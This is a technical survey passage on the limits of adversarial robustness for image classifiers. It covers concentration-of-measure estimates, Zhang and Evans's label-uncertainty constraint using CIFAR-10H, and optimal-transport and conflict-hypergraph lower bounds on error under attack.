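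5. Count the images within ε of each half-space, and keep the half-space with the fewest.
6. Measure that half-space and its expansion on the other half of the dataset.

Raising a component's entries to a power moves its direction towards a single coordinate. For example, the absolute weights of a component with entries 0.8 and 0.6 sum to 1.4. Squaring the entries and rescaling to unit length gives 0.87 and 0.49, which sum to 1.36. The tenth power gives 0.998 and 0.056, which sum to 1.05. Images may vary less along the new direction, but an ℓ∞ attacker can also move them less along it, and trying different powers finds a good compromise. This doesn't help under ℓ2, because ‖w‖₂ is always 1. The half-space that Gilmer and colleagues measured on MNIST in 2018 corresponds to the first component with no power applied.

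This is a heuristic, so it may miss the best half-space, but it is fairly quick. Prescott and colleagues needed about two days to estimate CIFAR-10's concentration at 16/255 for a range of sample sizes, and they report that the box method was at least five times slower.

### Why the 2019 estimates were too high

Suppose a search over a collection G returns a region E. Write h_G for the smallest expansion available in the collection, and ĥ_G for the same quantity computed from the search sample. Prescott and colleagues split the error of the estimate into three parts:

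$$h-\hat\mu(E_\varepsilon)=\underbrace{(h-h_G)}_{\text{modelling}}+\underbrace{(h_G-\hat h_G)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{(\hat h_G-\hat\mu(E_\varepsilon))}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Modelling error arises when the collection doesn't contain the best region, and optimisation error arises when the algorithm misses the best region in the collection. Both can only make the estimate too high. Sampling error can make it too high or too low, but a flexible collection usually fits peculiarities of the search sample, so the chosen region looks better on that sample than on new images.

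The 2019 results contain a clear sampling error. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues used 40 boxes, and the expanded region covered 13.69% of the images used for the search but 18.13% of new ones. At 16/255 they used 75 boxes, and the figures were 19.77% and 28.83%. They also found a large gap of the same kind with regions defined by a neural network.

Sampling error is not the main problem, though. Even on the images used to find it, the box region at 8/255 grew to more than twice the 6.28% that the half-space method later achieved on new images. Most of the remaining excess is probably optimisation error because, as in the Gaussian test, the box collection includes half-spaces that the algorithm never tries.

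### The 2021 results

In the Gaussian test with α = 5%, the half-space method gave 26.37%, close to the true value of 25.95%, whereas boxes had given 89.75%. Most of the excess comes from the chosen region holding 5.20% of the probability instead of 5%. With α = 50%, the method gave 84.18%, and the true value is 84.13%. The algorithm was designed around Gaussian theory, so this test is easy for it and the results on images matter more. All percentages below come from images not used in the search.

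| Dataset | α | ℓ∞ budget | Box region after growing | Half-space | Half-space after growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.22% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.27% | 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 11.56% | 5.33% | 6.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.87% | 5.24% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.23% | 5.56% |
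| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.14% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.22% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 5.19% | 7.34% |

The box figure for Fashion-MNIST at 0.3 comes from Mahloujifar and colleagues. Prescott and colleagues' table, the source of the 17.46% quoted earlier, mistakenly gives the result on the search images.

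At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the half-space gains about 1 percentage point, compared with 12 for the box region. The half-space result is close to the 6.4% calculated above for Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The new figures also overturn the 2019 comparison on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, which suggested that concentration could explain most of the accuracy an adversarially trained network loses under attack. Expanding the half-space by that budget increases its measure by only half a percentage point, so concentration explains almost none of the lost accuracy.

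Prescott and colleagues argue that half-spaces are better for every ℓp norm, but they ran experiments only for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, the 2019 paper compares balls with half-spaces chosen by Gilmer and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10 the two are about equal, with regions growing to 5.83% for balls and 5.93% for half-spaces at a budget of 0.4905. On MNIST balls are much better, with regions growing to 10.09% for balls and 23.40% for half-spaces at a budget of 4.74. A search over more directions might narrow that gap, but the claim that half-spaces are always better lacks support for ℓ2.

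### Intrinsic robustness between two values

The concentration function cannot fall below α, and the half-space's expansion limits it from above. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gives

$$5\%\ \le\ h(\mu,0.05,8/255)\ \le\ 6.28\%,$$

and therefore an intrinsic robustness between about 93.7% and 95%. With 30,000 test images, the standard error of the 6.28% is about 0.14 points.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the search was, or on CIFAR-10 being Gaussian or the best region being a half-space. Apart from sampling error, the modelling and optimisation errors can't exceed the 1.3 points between the two limits. In 2019 the corresponding range was 81.9% to 95%, so concentration could still have mattered. The widest range implied by the new table, for Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, is only 3 points.

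For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the 2019 estimate using balls had already given a narrow range, from 94.2% to 95% at a budget of 0.4905. On MNIST, at a budget of 4.74, the range is still 89.9% to 99%, so concentration could matter more there.

The best robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 4.24% of clean images and about 25% under attack at 8/255. The same half-space applies to this network because it contains 5.22% of the probability, which is more than 4.24%. Concentration therefore cannot force classifiers with that much clean error to have more than 6.28% error under attack. It explains at most about 2 of the 21 points the network loses to the attack, so something else must explain the other 19. In 2021, Zhang and Evans used the half-space search to estimate the intrinsic robustness of classifiers with about 8% clean error. Their estimate was about 90%, while the best trained classifier of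 that kind had 66%.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that estimates of concentration cover only low-resolution datasets. For ℓ∞ attacks, higher resolution is unlikely to change the answer. If a region contains all images in which one particular colour value exceeds a threshold, expanding it by ε adds only the images in which that value is within ε of the threshold, however many other pixels they have. This reasoning doesn't extend to ℓ2, because an ℓ2 attacker can use the whole perturbation allowance on that one value.

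The calculation does not show that anyone can train a classifier with 93.7% robustness. It does not use the labels, so the range would still be 93.7% to 95% if every possible image had a random class. In that case, no classifier could learn to predict the classes of new images from any amount of training data.

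## Adding label uncertainty to the estimate

The half-space estimate lets a classifier's errors fall anywhere, including on images that no trained classifier would get wrong. This is Zhang and Evans's main objection to limits based on concentration alone. Training a classifier means learning how labels depend on images, so they argue that a realistic limit should cover only classifiers that some training method could produce.

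Nobody can describe exactly which classifiers are trainable, so Zhang and Evans looked for a property that trained classifiers share. They proposed that these classifiers tend to err on images that people also find hard to label, and repeated the search for robust error regions with this as an extra requirement.

### Two Gaussian classes

The most robust error region can be very different from any that a trained classifier would produce. In one simple example, two equally likely classes form Gaussian clusters centred at −θ and θ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The true label of x is the sign of θ·x, so the class boundary is a hyperplane halfway between the clusters. For ℓ2 attacks, Zhang and Evans prove that the error region with the smallest ε-expansion is a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other.

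For the proof, let α₋ and α₊ be the probabilities of a region E under the two clusters, so that their average is α. Applying the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to each cluster, with σ = 1, gives

$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_-)+\varepsilon\big)+\tfrac12\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_+)+\varepsilon\big).$$

The right-hand side is smallest when α₋ and α₊ are as unequal as possible. No region of probability α has a more unequal split than the half-space at the far end of one cluster, and the two sides are equal for that half-space.

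Suppose the centres are 4 apart, σ is 1 and the classifier has a risk of 5%. The best half-space starts 3.28 from the class boundary, beyond the cluster's centre at 2. With a budget of 1, it grows to cover 19.5% of inputs. A classifier that puts its threshold 0.74 too far towards one cluster also has a risk of 5%, but its error region grows to cover 27.7% of inputs.

Classifiers trained on limited data typically misplace a threshold. The more robust classifier has to put the boundary in exactly the right place and then mislabel the inputs farthest from it, which are among the easiest in the task. Even copying the label of the nearest training example would usually get them right.

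### Scoring an image

Zhang and Evans measure how hard an image is to label by comparing the label in the dataset with the judgments of many people. Let η(x) be the soft label of image x, which gives the share of people who choose each class, and let c(x) be the label assigned by the dataset. The label uncertainty of the image is

$$\mathrm{LU}(x)=1-\eta(x)_{c(x)}+\max_{y\neq c(x)}\eta(x)_y.$$

If 60% of people call a picture a cat, 40% call it a dog, and the dataset labels it a cat, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. If 10% call it a cat and 90% call it a dog, with the same dataset label, the score is 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8.

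A score of 0 means that everyone chose the assigned label. A score of 1 means that people chose another class as often as the assigned one, and a score of 2 means that everyone chose the same other class. The score therefore reflects both ambiguity and mislabelling. A clear photograph of a dog scores 2 if it is labelled "cat" in the dataset, and a classifier that answers "dog" then counts as wrong.

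The label uncertainty of a region E, written LU(E), is the average score of the inputs in it. In the two-Gaussian example, the natural soft label for an input is the probability that each cluster produced it. The half-space at the far end of a cluster has a label uncertainty of about one in a million, and the region between the true threshold and the misplaced one has a label uncertainty of 0.39. Requiring a modest minimum label uncertainty would exclude the classifier that errs on the half-space and keep the one that misplaces the threshold.

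### The constrained problem

Zhang and Evans add such a minimum, γ, to the definition of the concentration function:

$$\text{minimise }\ \mu(E_\varepsilon)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(E)\ge\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{LU}(E)\ge\gamma.$$

The solution equals one minus the intrinsic robustness of the family of classifiers whose risk is at least α and whose error region has a label uncertainty of at least γ. The proof is the same as for ordinary concentration. Setting γ to 0 recovers the original problem. Raising γ removes classifiers from the family, so its intrinsic robustness can only stay the same or fall.

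Estimating the solution requires samples for the probabilities and human votes for the soft labels. Suppose the estimated soft labels differ from the true ones by δ_η on average, adding up the differences over all classes. For a collection of regions with complexity penalty φ, Zhang and Evans's Theorem 5.1 bounds the error in the estimated score of every region with probability at least α. With probability at least 1 − φ(m, δ), this error is at most

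$$\frac{4\delta+\delta_\eta}{\alpha-\delta}.$$

The published statement has an inequality reversed, which would make accurate estimates improbable, but the proof supports the version given here.

A further theorem shows that the estimate of the expansion converges to a value between the true solutions for the thresholds γ − δ_η/α and γ + δ_η/α. It assumes that the collection of regions and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates, and that the solution changes continuously near those thresholds. With exact soft labels, the estimate converges to the true solution.

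These guarantees are too weak to be of much use for a dataset of 10,000 images. With α = 5%, guaranteeing the score of a single region, chosen in advance, to within 0.05 at 95% confidence would take almost 5 million images. Dividing by α also multiplies any error in the soft labels by 20, so an average error of 0.01 could shift the threshold by 0.2. With 51 annotators, the error for an image with a true 90–10 split would typically be about 0.07. A shift as large as 0.2 is the worst case, where the labelling errors all lie inside the chosen region and push its score in the same direction, so the actual estimates may be much better than the theorems guarantee.

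### The search

The search algorithm adapts the greedy ball search from 2019. For ℓ∞ attacks it uses cubes instead of balls. The errors lie inside the cubes, whereas the 2019 box search put them outside its boxes. The algorithm builds up the error region one ball or cube at a time:

1. Take every image in the search sample as a possible centre, and try a range of sizes around it.
2. Discard any ball whose newly captured images have an average label uncertainty below γ.
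3. Among the remaining balls, keep the one with the fewest additional images within ε of it.
4. Repeat until the balls together hold a share α of the images.

Zhang and Evans then measured the region and its expansion on images that the search had not used.

### Human labels for CIFAR-10

The soft labels came from CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues built from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture, with the positions of the labels shuffled between participants. An obvious image appeared after every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. This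 left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

Peterson and colleagues wanted images that people would disagree about, and they chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes mistakes more likely. People rarely disagree about high-resolution photographs of clearly distinct objects. The scores therefore partly reflect the low resolution of the images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

They studied the soft labels as training data and found that, across eight network designs, using them instead of a single label per image raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. They also reported that the networks became more resistant to adversarial attacks.

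Zhang and Evans give inconsistent counts of uncertain images in CIFAR-10H. They write that about 2% of the images, or 200, score above 0.7, but also that some 400 score above 1.2, even though every image above 1.2 is also above 0.7. The 2% figure is more credible. It also appears in an earlier workshop paper, *Incorporating Label Uncertainty in Intrinsic Robustness Measures* (2021), which does not mention the 400. In addition, a score above 1.2 means that annotators clearly preferred a class other than the assigned one. *CROWDLAB* (2022), a paper on combining the judgments of several annotators, found that the majority vote in CIFAR-10H is a highly accurate guide to the original labels, which would be hard to reconcile with 400 such images.

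The counts of unanimous images also differ. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that more than 80% of the dataset is unanimous, while Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found only 35.7%. The higher figure probably includes images with one or two dissenting votes. Zhang and Evans found that more than 80% of images score below 0.1, and an image can score that low even if two of its 51 annotators dissent.

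### Where trained classifiers err

To find out whether classifiers err on hard-to-label images, Zhang and Evans trained five network architectures with standard training and saved a copy of each network every five epochs. They also trained two architectures with two versions of adversarial training. For each saved network, they computed the average label uncertainty of the test images it misclassified. More accurate networks had higher averages, as expected if networks learn the clear images first.

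The average label uncertainty was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the errors of the leading robust models on RobustBench, and below 0.1 for all test images. The errors therefore had about twice the label uncertainty of a random set of images, or more.

But 0.2 is still a low score, corresponding to one annotator in ten choosing a different class. Zhang and Evans overstated the result when they presented it on a slide headed "Most Errors in High-Uncertainty Regions". If a model's errors have an average score of at most 0.23, no more than a third of them can score above 0.7. For a model with 10% clean error, the limit is about a fifth, because it gets 1,000 test images wrong and only about 200 images in the whole test set score above 0.7.

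### The estimates

Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17, the bottom of the range for the leading models. Only the test images have soft labels, so they used 5,000 of them for the search and the other 5,000 for measurement, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the average results for α = 5%.

| Norm and budget | Intrinsic robustness estimate, labels ignored | Estimate with γ = 0.17 |
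|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the benchmark budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the extra requirement lowers the estimate by less than 2 points. The drop at 8/255 is 1.4 points, not much larger than the constrained estimate's standard deviation of 1.0 across the five splits. The drop grows with the budget and reaches 9 points at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, three times the benchmark value.

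Zhang and Evans emphasise a different setting, in which the estimate drops a lot even at the usual budget of 8/255. For classifiers with about 8% clean error, it drops from 90% to 82%, while the best trained classifier of that kind had 66%.

Raising the clean error from 5% to 8% lowers the constrained estimate by 9 points, three times the increase in clean error. Most likely, the search uses up the isolated groups of uncertain images first and then has to place its cubes in more crowded parts of the dataset. If so, some of the drop comes from the search rather than the task.

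### Is the new limit more accurate?

Like the earlier searches, Zhang and Evans's search gives only a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. They found that, apart from sampling error, some classifier with about 8% clean error and sufficiently uncertain errors is at least 82% robust. But they describe 82% as the maximum robustness one can hope for from a classifier with at least 8% clean error, and they say in their abstract that including label uncertainty gives "more accurate intrinsic robustness measures".

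The only proven upper bound for this family is 1 − α, or 92%, so its intrinsic robustness could be between about 82% and 92%. For all imperfect classifiers with 8% clean error, the range is about 90% to 92%. The true effect of the label requirement could therefore be between zero and 10 points.

There are two reasons to think that the constrained limit is well above 82%. First, the algorithm is stricter than the problem it is meant to solve. The problem requires an average score of 0.17 over the whole error region, but the algorithm requires it of every ball or cube.

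About 2% of CIFAR-10 test images have a label uncertainty score above 0.7. If an error region holding 8% of the images included all of these, its average score would be at least 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.08 = 0.175, even if every other image in it scored 0. Three quarters of the region could then be clear images in whatever positions are hardest to attack. The algorithm cannot find such a region because it discards every cube of clear images. This calculation doesn't establish a higher limit, however, because simple shapes might not be able to capture the uncertain images without also capturing many others.

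The second reason is that Zhang and Evans applied the label requirement only to balls and cubes. Without that requirement, half-spaces gave a higher estimate than cubes (93.7% versus 92.4% at 8/255 with α = 5%). A half-space search with the label requirement might raise the constrained estimate too.

As a different kind of evidence for accuracy, Zhang and Evans note that the new estimate is closer to the robustness of the best trained models. But narrowing the family towards existing models always tends to bring the limit closer to their performance. If the error region had to be exactly that of the best network, the limit would be 66%, which would match experiment perfectly, but we would learn nothing about whether a better network is possible.

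The threshold of 0.17 has the same problem, because it depends on which networks were on RobustBench in 2021. A threshold of 0.23 would have been about as easy to justify. Since then, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen from 66% to 75%, and clean error has fallen, on the same images and labels. Closeness to the best model of 2021 was therefore a poor guide to the limit of the task.

Zhang and Evans still have a good reason to restrict the family, since they want to exclude classifiers that nobody would train. They call the method an initial step towards a realistic limit, and in the two-Gaussian example it removes the right classifier. Their measurements also suggest that the restriction would suit future models, because label uncertainty rose as networks became more accurate. A better network would therefore probably still score above 0.17 and belong to the family. A proven upper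 bound for this family would be more useful than one for all imperfect classifiers, but the search cannot prove such a bound.

### How much do uncertain images explain?

In the blog post *ICLR 2022*, Zhang suggests that uncertain inputs "may explain more fundamentally" than concentration why robust models remain vulnerable. For classifiers with 8% clean error at 8/255, the paper attributes 8 points of the vulnerability to ordinary mistakes, 2 to concentration and another 8 to uncertain inputs. This breakdown does not explain the remaining 16 points between the 82% estimate and the best network's 66%.

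Because the estimates are lower bounds, the 8 points attributed to uncertain inputs may overstate their contribution. A better search could reduce their share to almost nothing.

The table allows a similar calculation for the best current network, which has 4.2% clean error and about 25% error under attack. At 8/255, the constrained region for α = 5% held 4.9% of the measurement images and grew to 9.0%. A classifier could therefore be as inaccurate as this network on clean images, make errors with a label uncertainty of about 0.17, and still have only 9% error under attack. On these figures, concentration and uncertain labels together explain at most about 5 of the 21 points that the network loses to the attack. The share could be larger if the network's errors have a label uncertainty well above 0.17, which is possible because the label uncertainty of errors tends to be higher for more accurate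 classifiers.

Zhang and Evans also ran a more direct test, in which a classifier may decline to classify the most uncertain images. They used a 2019 network by Yair Carmon and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 59.5% at 8/255. When the network skipped the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7, its clean accuracy on the rest rose to 90.3% and its robust accuracy to 60.4%.

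Abstaining on 2% of the images could have raised robust accuracy to at most 60.7%, and only if the network had failed on every one of them under attack. Zhang and Evans describe the result as promising because it comes close to that maximum. Of the 200 images the network skipped, it had misclassified about 80 without an attack and about 170 with one.

However, the network fails under attack on about 4,050 test images. The 200 most uncertain images account for only about 4% of those failures and about 8% of its ordinary errors. The network is much more likely to misclassify an image if people strongly disagree about its label, but almost all of its errors, with or without an attack, are on images whose labels people mostly agree on. Some of these errors might still come from milder disagreement, or from clear images being close to ambiguous ones.

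Abstention would be harder in practice than in this test. The scores came from the votes of about 51 people on each original image, and an ordinary classifier has no such votes for a new picture. It also receives the picture after the attacker has altered it, so a program that estimates label uncertainty would have to withstand the attack too.

### Doing without human votes

The need for soft labels also limits the estimates, because most image datasets have one label per image and collecting 50 judgments for each is expensive. Zhang and Evans therefore tried to replace the annotators with confident learning, which uses a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to identify labels that are probably wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had already used this method successfully to find label errors in ten test sets. After people checked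 the suspect labels, the paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The procedure identified 2,916 errors in ImageNet's validation set alone.

Confident learning failed as a substitute for human label uncertainty. Zhang and Evans trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training images and used confident learning to flag suspect labels in the test set. More than 30% of the flagged images had a human label uncertainty of 0, meaning every annotator had agreed with the original label. They then varied how many images the method flagged, and at every setting fewer than a quarter of the flagged images had a human label uncertainty above 0.5. A network can be uncertain about an image that people find obvious, so a limit based on its uncertainty would partly measure that network's weaknesses.

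This problem remains in newer networks. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained models from three families and compared their uncertainty with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a dataset of facial expressions. They measured uncertainty by each model's confidence, by the spread of its predicted probabilities, and by disagreement among the eight models. The rank correlations between single-model uncertainty and human disagreement were only 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 means identical ordering of the images, and disagreement among the models was only modestly better. On CIFAR-10H, all eight models gave the same answer for 83.5% of the images. For about half of all the images, the models were unanimous but the annotators disagreed.

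Some of that gap arises because one careless click among 51 votes is enough to count as disagreement. The weak correlations don't depend on unanimity, so they are a better reason to doubt that model scores can replace human ones. A cheaper option may be to combine a classifier with a few human votes. *CROWDLAB* does this to estimate how reliable each consensus label is, and it gives the classifier less weight as more people label the image. But it estimates whether a label is correct, so it would need some adaptation to estimate how a large group's votes would split.

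Zhang and Evans's estimates cover only CIFAR-10, and no later work appears to have repeated them with a stronger search or on another dataset. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also argues that uncertain labels limit robustness, but it derives a minimum error from inputs that have no certain label and the inputs close to them, without searching for the best error region.

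## Limits computed from the distances between classes

Limits based on the labels apply even to perfect classifiers, whereas the searches for robust error regions cover only classifiers that make mistakes. These limits use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the original image's label.

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can turn either one into the picture halfway between them, so a classifier cannot be robust on both. Researchers call such a pair a conflict, and the least possible error under attack depends on which pictures in the dataset conflict with each other.

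### Four pictures on a line

A picture with only one pixel is a point on a line. In this example, two cats, A and B, are at 0 and 3, and two dogs, C and D, are at 1.5 and 5.5. The budget is ε = 1, so pictures of different classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart.

A conflict graph has a dot for each picture and a line between any two that conflict. Here lines connect C to A and B, which are each 1.5 away. D has no lines, because its nearest cat is 2.5 away. A and B have the same label, so they never conflict.

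A classifier can be robust on a set of pictures only if no line joins two of them. The largest such set is A, B and D, so the least possible error is one in four. The classifier that answers "cat" below 4.25 and "dog" above it achieves this, failing only on C. The two conflicts force only one error because both involve the dog C.

If the budget rises to 1.3, B and D also conflict. The conflicting pairs A–C and B–D share no picture, and each forces at least one error, so the lowest possible error is now one half. A classifier that always outputs "cat" also has this error.

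### Two classes and optimal transport

With two classes, the lowest possible error equals the largest number of conflicts that can be chosen without using any picture twice, divided by the number of pictures. This is the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about graphs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extended it from finite sets of pictures to probability distributions.

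Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. In this case, moving an input x from one class onto an input x′ from the other costs nothing if they are at most 2ε apart, and costs 1 otherwise. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of two equally likely classes, and let π be any way of pairing inputs from one with inputs from the other. The cheapest cost and the minimum error are

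$$D_\varepsilon=\min_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\big],\qquad R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

For the four pictures at ε = 1, the best pairing matches A with C at a cost of 0 and B with D at a cost of 1. The average cost is 1/2, so the minimum error is 1/4, as before.

Half of the proof repeats the argument about halfway pictures. In any pairing, the pairs that cost nothing make up a share 1 − D of the total, and the attacker can win on at least one member of each. The other half needs a classifier that does no worse than this. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, gave a short proof using a theorem by Volker Strassen, which expresses the cheapest cost through sets instead of pairings:

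$$D_\varepsilon=\sup_A\ \big\{p_1(A)-p_0(A_{2\varepsilon})\big\}.$$

Here A₂ε is the set of all points within 2ε of A. A set A that nearly attains the maximum yields a classifier that answers "class 1" at every point within ε of A. At ε = 0 the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest error possible without an attacker. If the attacker can match the two classes completely, D is 0 and no classifier does better than a coin toss.

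Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and means μ and −μ. The attacker's best strategy is to shift each class towards the other by a fixed perturbation, and the best classifier has a flat boundary. For two round clusters with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart, the minimum error is 2.3% without an attacker and 15.9% under an ℓ2 budget of 1.

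An ℓ∞ budget can do much more damage. Suppose each input has one strong feature, with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 900 weak features, with means 0.1 and −0.1. Within each class, the features are independent and have standard deviation 1. Without an attack, the best classifier has an error of 0.08%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift the means of every weak feature to 0 and those of the strong feature to 0.9 and −0.9. The formula from Bhagoji and colleagues then gives a minimum error of 18.4% for any classifier, however much data it is trained on.

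### More than two classes

With three or more classes, checking pairs of images is not enough, because an attacker may be able to move three images to the same point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the conflict graph with a conflict hypergraph. Each hyperedge is a set of images, each from a different class, that an attacker can turn into the same image.

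Let p_v be the probability of image v, and let q_v be the probability of the correct label that a classifier guarantees for v under any allowed attack. At the common picture of a hyperedge, the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the guarantees for the images in that hyperedge cannot add up to more than 1. Dai and colleagues proved that these are the only restrictions:

$$1-R^*_\varepsilon=\max_q\ \sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0,\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

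This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. For the three classes at the corners of a triangle, which conflict only in pairs, it gives a minimum error of 1/2, as before. A three-way hyperedge would raise this to 2/3. If one of three such images has a probability of 0.6, the classifier should protect that one, with or without the hyperedge. The paper presents its formula for these small cases as the minimum error, but its linear program shows that the formula gives the maximum accuracy.

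García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim reached an equivalent result for general distributions through multimarginal optimal transport, which matches more than two distributions at once. In one version, the attacker moves each class by at most ε to make the classes overlap. The classifier then picks the most probable class at each point, so its accuracy is the sum of these largest probabilities, which the attacker tries to minimize. With three equally likely images that conflict only in pairs, the attacker sends half of each image's probability to each of its two halfway pictures. Each halfway picture receives 1/6 from each of two classes, and the classifier can get only one of the two right, so the three pictures contribute 1/6 each to its accuracy, or 1/2 in total.

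García Trillos and García Trillos extended these results in October 2025 from the share of errors to any convex loss. Engineers usually train networks with one such loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The classifier that minimizes cross-entropy can differ from the one that makes the fewest errors. For the four pictures at ε = 1, the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy, 0.48, gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 wherever an attacker could have moved either a cat or C. If it answered at random with these probabilities, it would be wrong a third of the time, while the minimum is a quarter. Always choosing the more probable label would bring its error down to that minimum. When a dataset has no conflicts, the minimum error and the minimum cross-entropy are both zero.

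### Limits for the image datasets

The calculation is simple for two classes. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each class, computed all 4 million distances between images in different classes, and marked each distance as above or below 2ε. They then used a standard matching algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of images across the two classes with the most pairs below 2ε.

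The computation is much harder with ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about 10³⁷ sets of images could be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues used only the small hyperedges. Leaving out the rest removes restrictions on the classifier, so the result is still a lower bound on the error. For an upper bound, they adapted the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory. Their method puts the images in random order and keeps each one that comes before every image it conflicts with. No two of the remaining images conflict, and an image with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). These probabilities add up to the average number of images kept, so some classifier can protect at least that many.

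The two bounds nearly coincide at small budgets. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the benchmark value, including the 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way hyperedges did not change the lower bound. At such budgets, the conflicts between pairs of images are enough to compute it. A quicker method, which combines separate limits for each pair of classes, gives a much looser bound.

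| Dataset | Classes | Norm and budget | Least possible error on the sampled images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cats and horses | ℓ∞, up to about 51/255 | 0 | Bhagoji and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Cats and dogs | ℓ∞, up to at least 40/255 | 0 | Pydi and Jog |
| MNIST | 3s and 7s | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 0 | Bhagoji and colleagues |
| MNIST | 3s and 7s | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 50% | Bhagoji and colleagues |
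| MNIST | All ten | ℓ2, 1.52 and 2.0 | 0 | Dai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | All ten | ℓ2, 1.0 and 2.0 | 0 | Dai and colleagues |

The jump to 50% on MNIST happens because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform mid-grey, so every image conflicts with every image of the other class.

Trained classifiers are far from these limits. At the ℓ2 budgets in the table, Dai and colleagues report errors of 27% and 44% for the best certified models on MNIST, and 60% and 80% on CIFAR-10. These figures overstate the gap, because an image counts as an error if the model's robustness on it can't be proved, even if no attack would succeed. But ordinary adversarial training also did badly on 3,000 pictures of planes, birds and ships. It could not get the error much below 60%, when guessing among the three classes would give 67% and the least possible error at that budget was close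 to zero.

The distance between classes is also a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to learn. Bhagoji and colleagues found that an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 budget to make two classes indistinguishable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST.

### Measured separations and a robust classifier

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. The last column shows what happened to the distances between training images when Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones.

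| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

This explains why the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is zero. Two images conflict at that budget only if no colour value differs by more than 16 steps out of 255. The closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54 steps in at least one value. The conflict graph therefore has no lines and the hypergraph has no hyperedges beyond single images, so nothing forces a classifier to make a mistake. The first conflict would appear at a budget of about 27/255.

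The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few bad examples. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The two copies conflict at every budget, including zero, but they account for at most one error in 73,257 images.

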